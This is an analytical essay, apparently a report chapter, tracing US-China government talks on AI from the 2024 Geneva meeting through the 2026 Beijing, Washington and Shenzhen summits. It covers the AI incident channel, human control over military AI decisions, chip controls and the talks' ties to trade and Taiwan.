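Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the conversation drifted from the risks of AI to politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in an interview that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap". This is an American's view of Chinese motives, but it is consistent with Beijing's reason for refusing nuclear talks in 2020.

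On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of this first round of diplomacy modest. The agreement required little, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and neither could check what the other had built. Biden's party had lost the presidential election 11 days earlier. If fear of voters makes leaders race, a departing president should find it easier to compromise. Biden did compromise, but on something that few voters would have opposed.

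Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks. The two governments did not hold another formal exchange on AI until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. China had suspended nuclear talks in July 2024 to protest arms sales to Taiwan, but the AI talks seem to have lapsed without a similar protest. The change of president and the 2025 trade war are more obvious reasons for the gap than Taiwan.

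### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to start talks between their governments.

Washington was less forthcoming about the dialogue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May presented Trump's visit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews. Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think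 tank CSIS, reports that the leaders discussed AI and computer security only lightly.

The two governments therefore agreed to talk but published no date or agenda. Four months later, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that nobody had signed anything and that the AI chips Washington had licensed for China were still not reaching the country.

### Washington, September 2026

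The first exchange took place shortly before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same month, the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, training a model on another model's output. Beijing had denied similar charges in April and called the new ones groundless.

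The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) lists what American and Chinese security experts wanted from the summit: red lines around nuclear systems, human control over serious cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The leaders agreed only on the hotline.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the two countries' agreement on AI seventh among the eight results. The governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

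*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the American version next to the Chinese one. The two are nearly identical, but the American version says the next exchange is due "by November" rather than in November. The larger difference is the name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI" throughout. Trump's term is also confusing because he uses it for all AI, not only for systems that far surpass humans.

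The White House announced an agreement that does not appear in the Chinese text, which is a reason to be careful with later results that American officials described in interviews.

Berkowitz also notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would have to disclose. If an AI agent built in China broke into an American power company, Beijing could use the channel to say that the agent had acted without orders, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. The channel would be more useful against criminals using a downloaded model, because both governments would want to stop them. It would also work only if the other side answered, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart during the balloon dispute of February 2023.

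### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders met again for about an hour on 19 November. A day later Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is unclear how far beyond, because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The second version would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a commander has started the operation.

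Trump separately told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase comes from Trump's account of the conversation, and it is too vague for anyone to tell whether either country is complying. Bessent's account the next day mentioned safeguards on military AI but not minimum guardrails.

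There seems to be no public report that officials held the exchange due in November, unless the governments count the leaders' conversation as that exchange. Trump and Xi had not yet met in Miami by 5 December. In a Fox News interview reported that day, Trump said he expected Xi at the G20 summit there in mid-December, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026).

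| Meeting | Result on AI | Who announced it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A first exchange of views | Both governments | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments | How to check it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An agreement to start talks | China formally, American officials informally | Date, agenda and participants |
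| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Both governments | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, and "minimum guardrails" | Bessent and Trump, in interviews | Which decisions, and what "minimum" means |

### Two countries at the table

Third countries did not visibly obstruct these talks. The main disputes before the Washington summit, over copying, chips, regulation and military risks, were all between the two governments. Other countries came up mainly as places where Chinese companies rent American chips. There is no sign that either side refused a limit on AI because of a third state, as Washington refused one on nuclear weapons in 2020.

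Meeting as a pair may even have helped the United States and China agree. Two months after declining to endorse the Seoul text, China accepted human control over nuclear weapons in a statement with the United States alone. Something similar may have happened in 2026. Both countries stayed out of the A Coruña text on military AI in February, and in November, if Bessent is right, they agreed on human involvement.

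This is suggestive, but the larger texts contained other commitments that the two governments may have disliked. The reason could also be status rather than the number of states. In a bilateral statement, China appears as America's equal, whereas at a large summit it is one of dozens of countries considering a text that others drafted. The United States also seems to prefer the smaller format. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

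The talks have not yet produced an agreement that a third state could undermine. A hotline between Washington and Beijing is useful whatever France or India does. A cap on computing power would be much less useful if another country could soon build AI as advanced as theirs, but neither government has publicly proposed such a cap in these talks.

### Taiwan and the trade truce

None of the eight results from Washington mentions Taiwan. A summary in ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan among the questions the meeting left unresolved. So the two governments could make small agreements on AI without settling the dispute, which is evidence against a strong version of the territorial explanation.

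It is harder to tell whether Washington delayed the arms package in exchange for the AI dialogue. After leaving Beijing in May, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked a lot about Taiwan" and suggested that he might reconsider the package. Beijing announced the dialogue a few days later. The timing fits a trade, but probably neither side was trading for AI talks. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* concludes that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce, prevent new tariffs and export controls, and get Washington to restrain Taiwan. An AI dialogue would have helped keep relations calm while China pursued those aims.

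Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, feared a trade of this kind. It urged Trump not to give up American leverage on Taiwan and technology for short-term stability.

The AI talks are more openly tied to trade than to Taiwan. Officials held the September exchange within the trade consultations, and Bessent, who leads the American side, also worked on the incident channel. This link gives the AI talks senior negotiators and a reason to meet regularly, but commercial disputes could again displace AI risks, as they did in Geneva. If the trade truce collapsed, the AI talks might well collapse too, and in September the leaders extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

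### Rewards for looking calm

In 2026 both leaders seemed to see an advantage in appearing to manage the competition as well as to compete. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted Trump's interview from Shenzhen as a "message of American resurgence". According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Ng thinks the meeting let Xi show that China could keep working with Washington while hosting a major economic summit.

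AI itself probably brought neither leader much of this reward. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, thought Trump might benefit at home after his party's losses in the midterm elections, but from selling more farm products to China. Voters can see the value of such sales more easily than the value of a communication channel.

Trump could also look both tough and calm. His administration tightened the chip rules on a Monday, under pressure from the Nvidia scandal, and he met Xi that Thursday. Leaders who can do both have little need to slow the race to appear to be managing it. It would be a harder test of the domestic explanation if a president had to defend an agreement that cost American companies money.

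### Cyberattacks as a reason to talk

A friendship between the leaders cannot easily explain when the talks resumed, though it may explain their tone. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed on a trade truce, but did not start talks on AI. By the following May, however, AI models had become much better at finding weaknesses in software.

Shortly before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks was a good reason to talk. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would soon be able to do much the same. Bessent had warned that AI could help attackers hit American banks on a large scale. He later concentrated on setting up the incident channel, which supports the view that fear of cyberattacks pushed Washington towards talks. There is less evidence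 that the same fear moved Beijing. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, sees a growing consensus on AI safety among the heads of leading laboratories in both countries, but laboratory heads do not set Chinese foreign policy.

A simpler explanation also fits the timing. A state visit gives officials a deadline and a reason to find something to announce, and Trump's trip to Beijing was the first by an American president since 2017.

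Fear of cyberattacks can justify racing as well as talking. In November Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The game theory described earlier gives mixed results on whether a shared danger makes rivals hold back. In 2026 such a danger may have led the two countries to talk, but neither slowed its AI development.

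### What the sceptics can point to

The agreements don't require either country to build less, test more or let inspectors in. Over the same months, the United States accused Chinese companies of theft and limited their access to American chips abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction, because the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement was probably possible for the same reason. An agreement that doesn't limit competition requires no sacrifice from either country's companies and gives hardliners in both capitals little to attack.

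Supporters of the talks judge them by whether they build lasting institutions. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working groups and military contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Institutions would matter a great deal because so much currently depends on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term will end. If the officials did miss their November exchange, the institutions are not yet working very well.

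Analysts also disagree about whether chip controls and safety talks can coexist. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical talks on safety harder. The talks have so far survived September's accusations and November's new chip rule. But Triolo may still be right that technical discussion will be harder, since Chinese engineers are unlikely to discuss their safety methods openly with a government that accuses them of stealing.

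The journalist Sebastian Mallaby goes further, suggesting that Washington consider loosening the controls in return for a pact on AI safety. This is the trade in the earlier example of issue linkage, and it works only if Washington offers something Beijing wants. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best chips they could legally buy, because China was trying to build its own. The United States might therefore have to offer more advanced chips to get real limits on AI, but Congress was moving to ban their sale.
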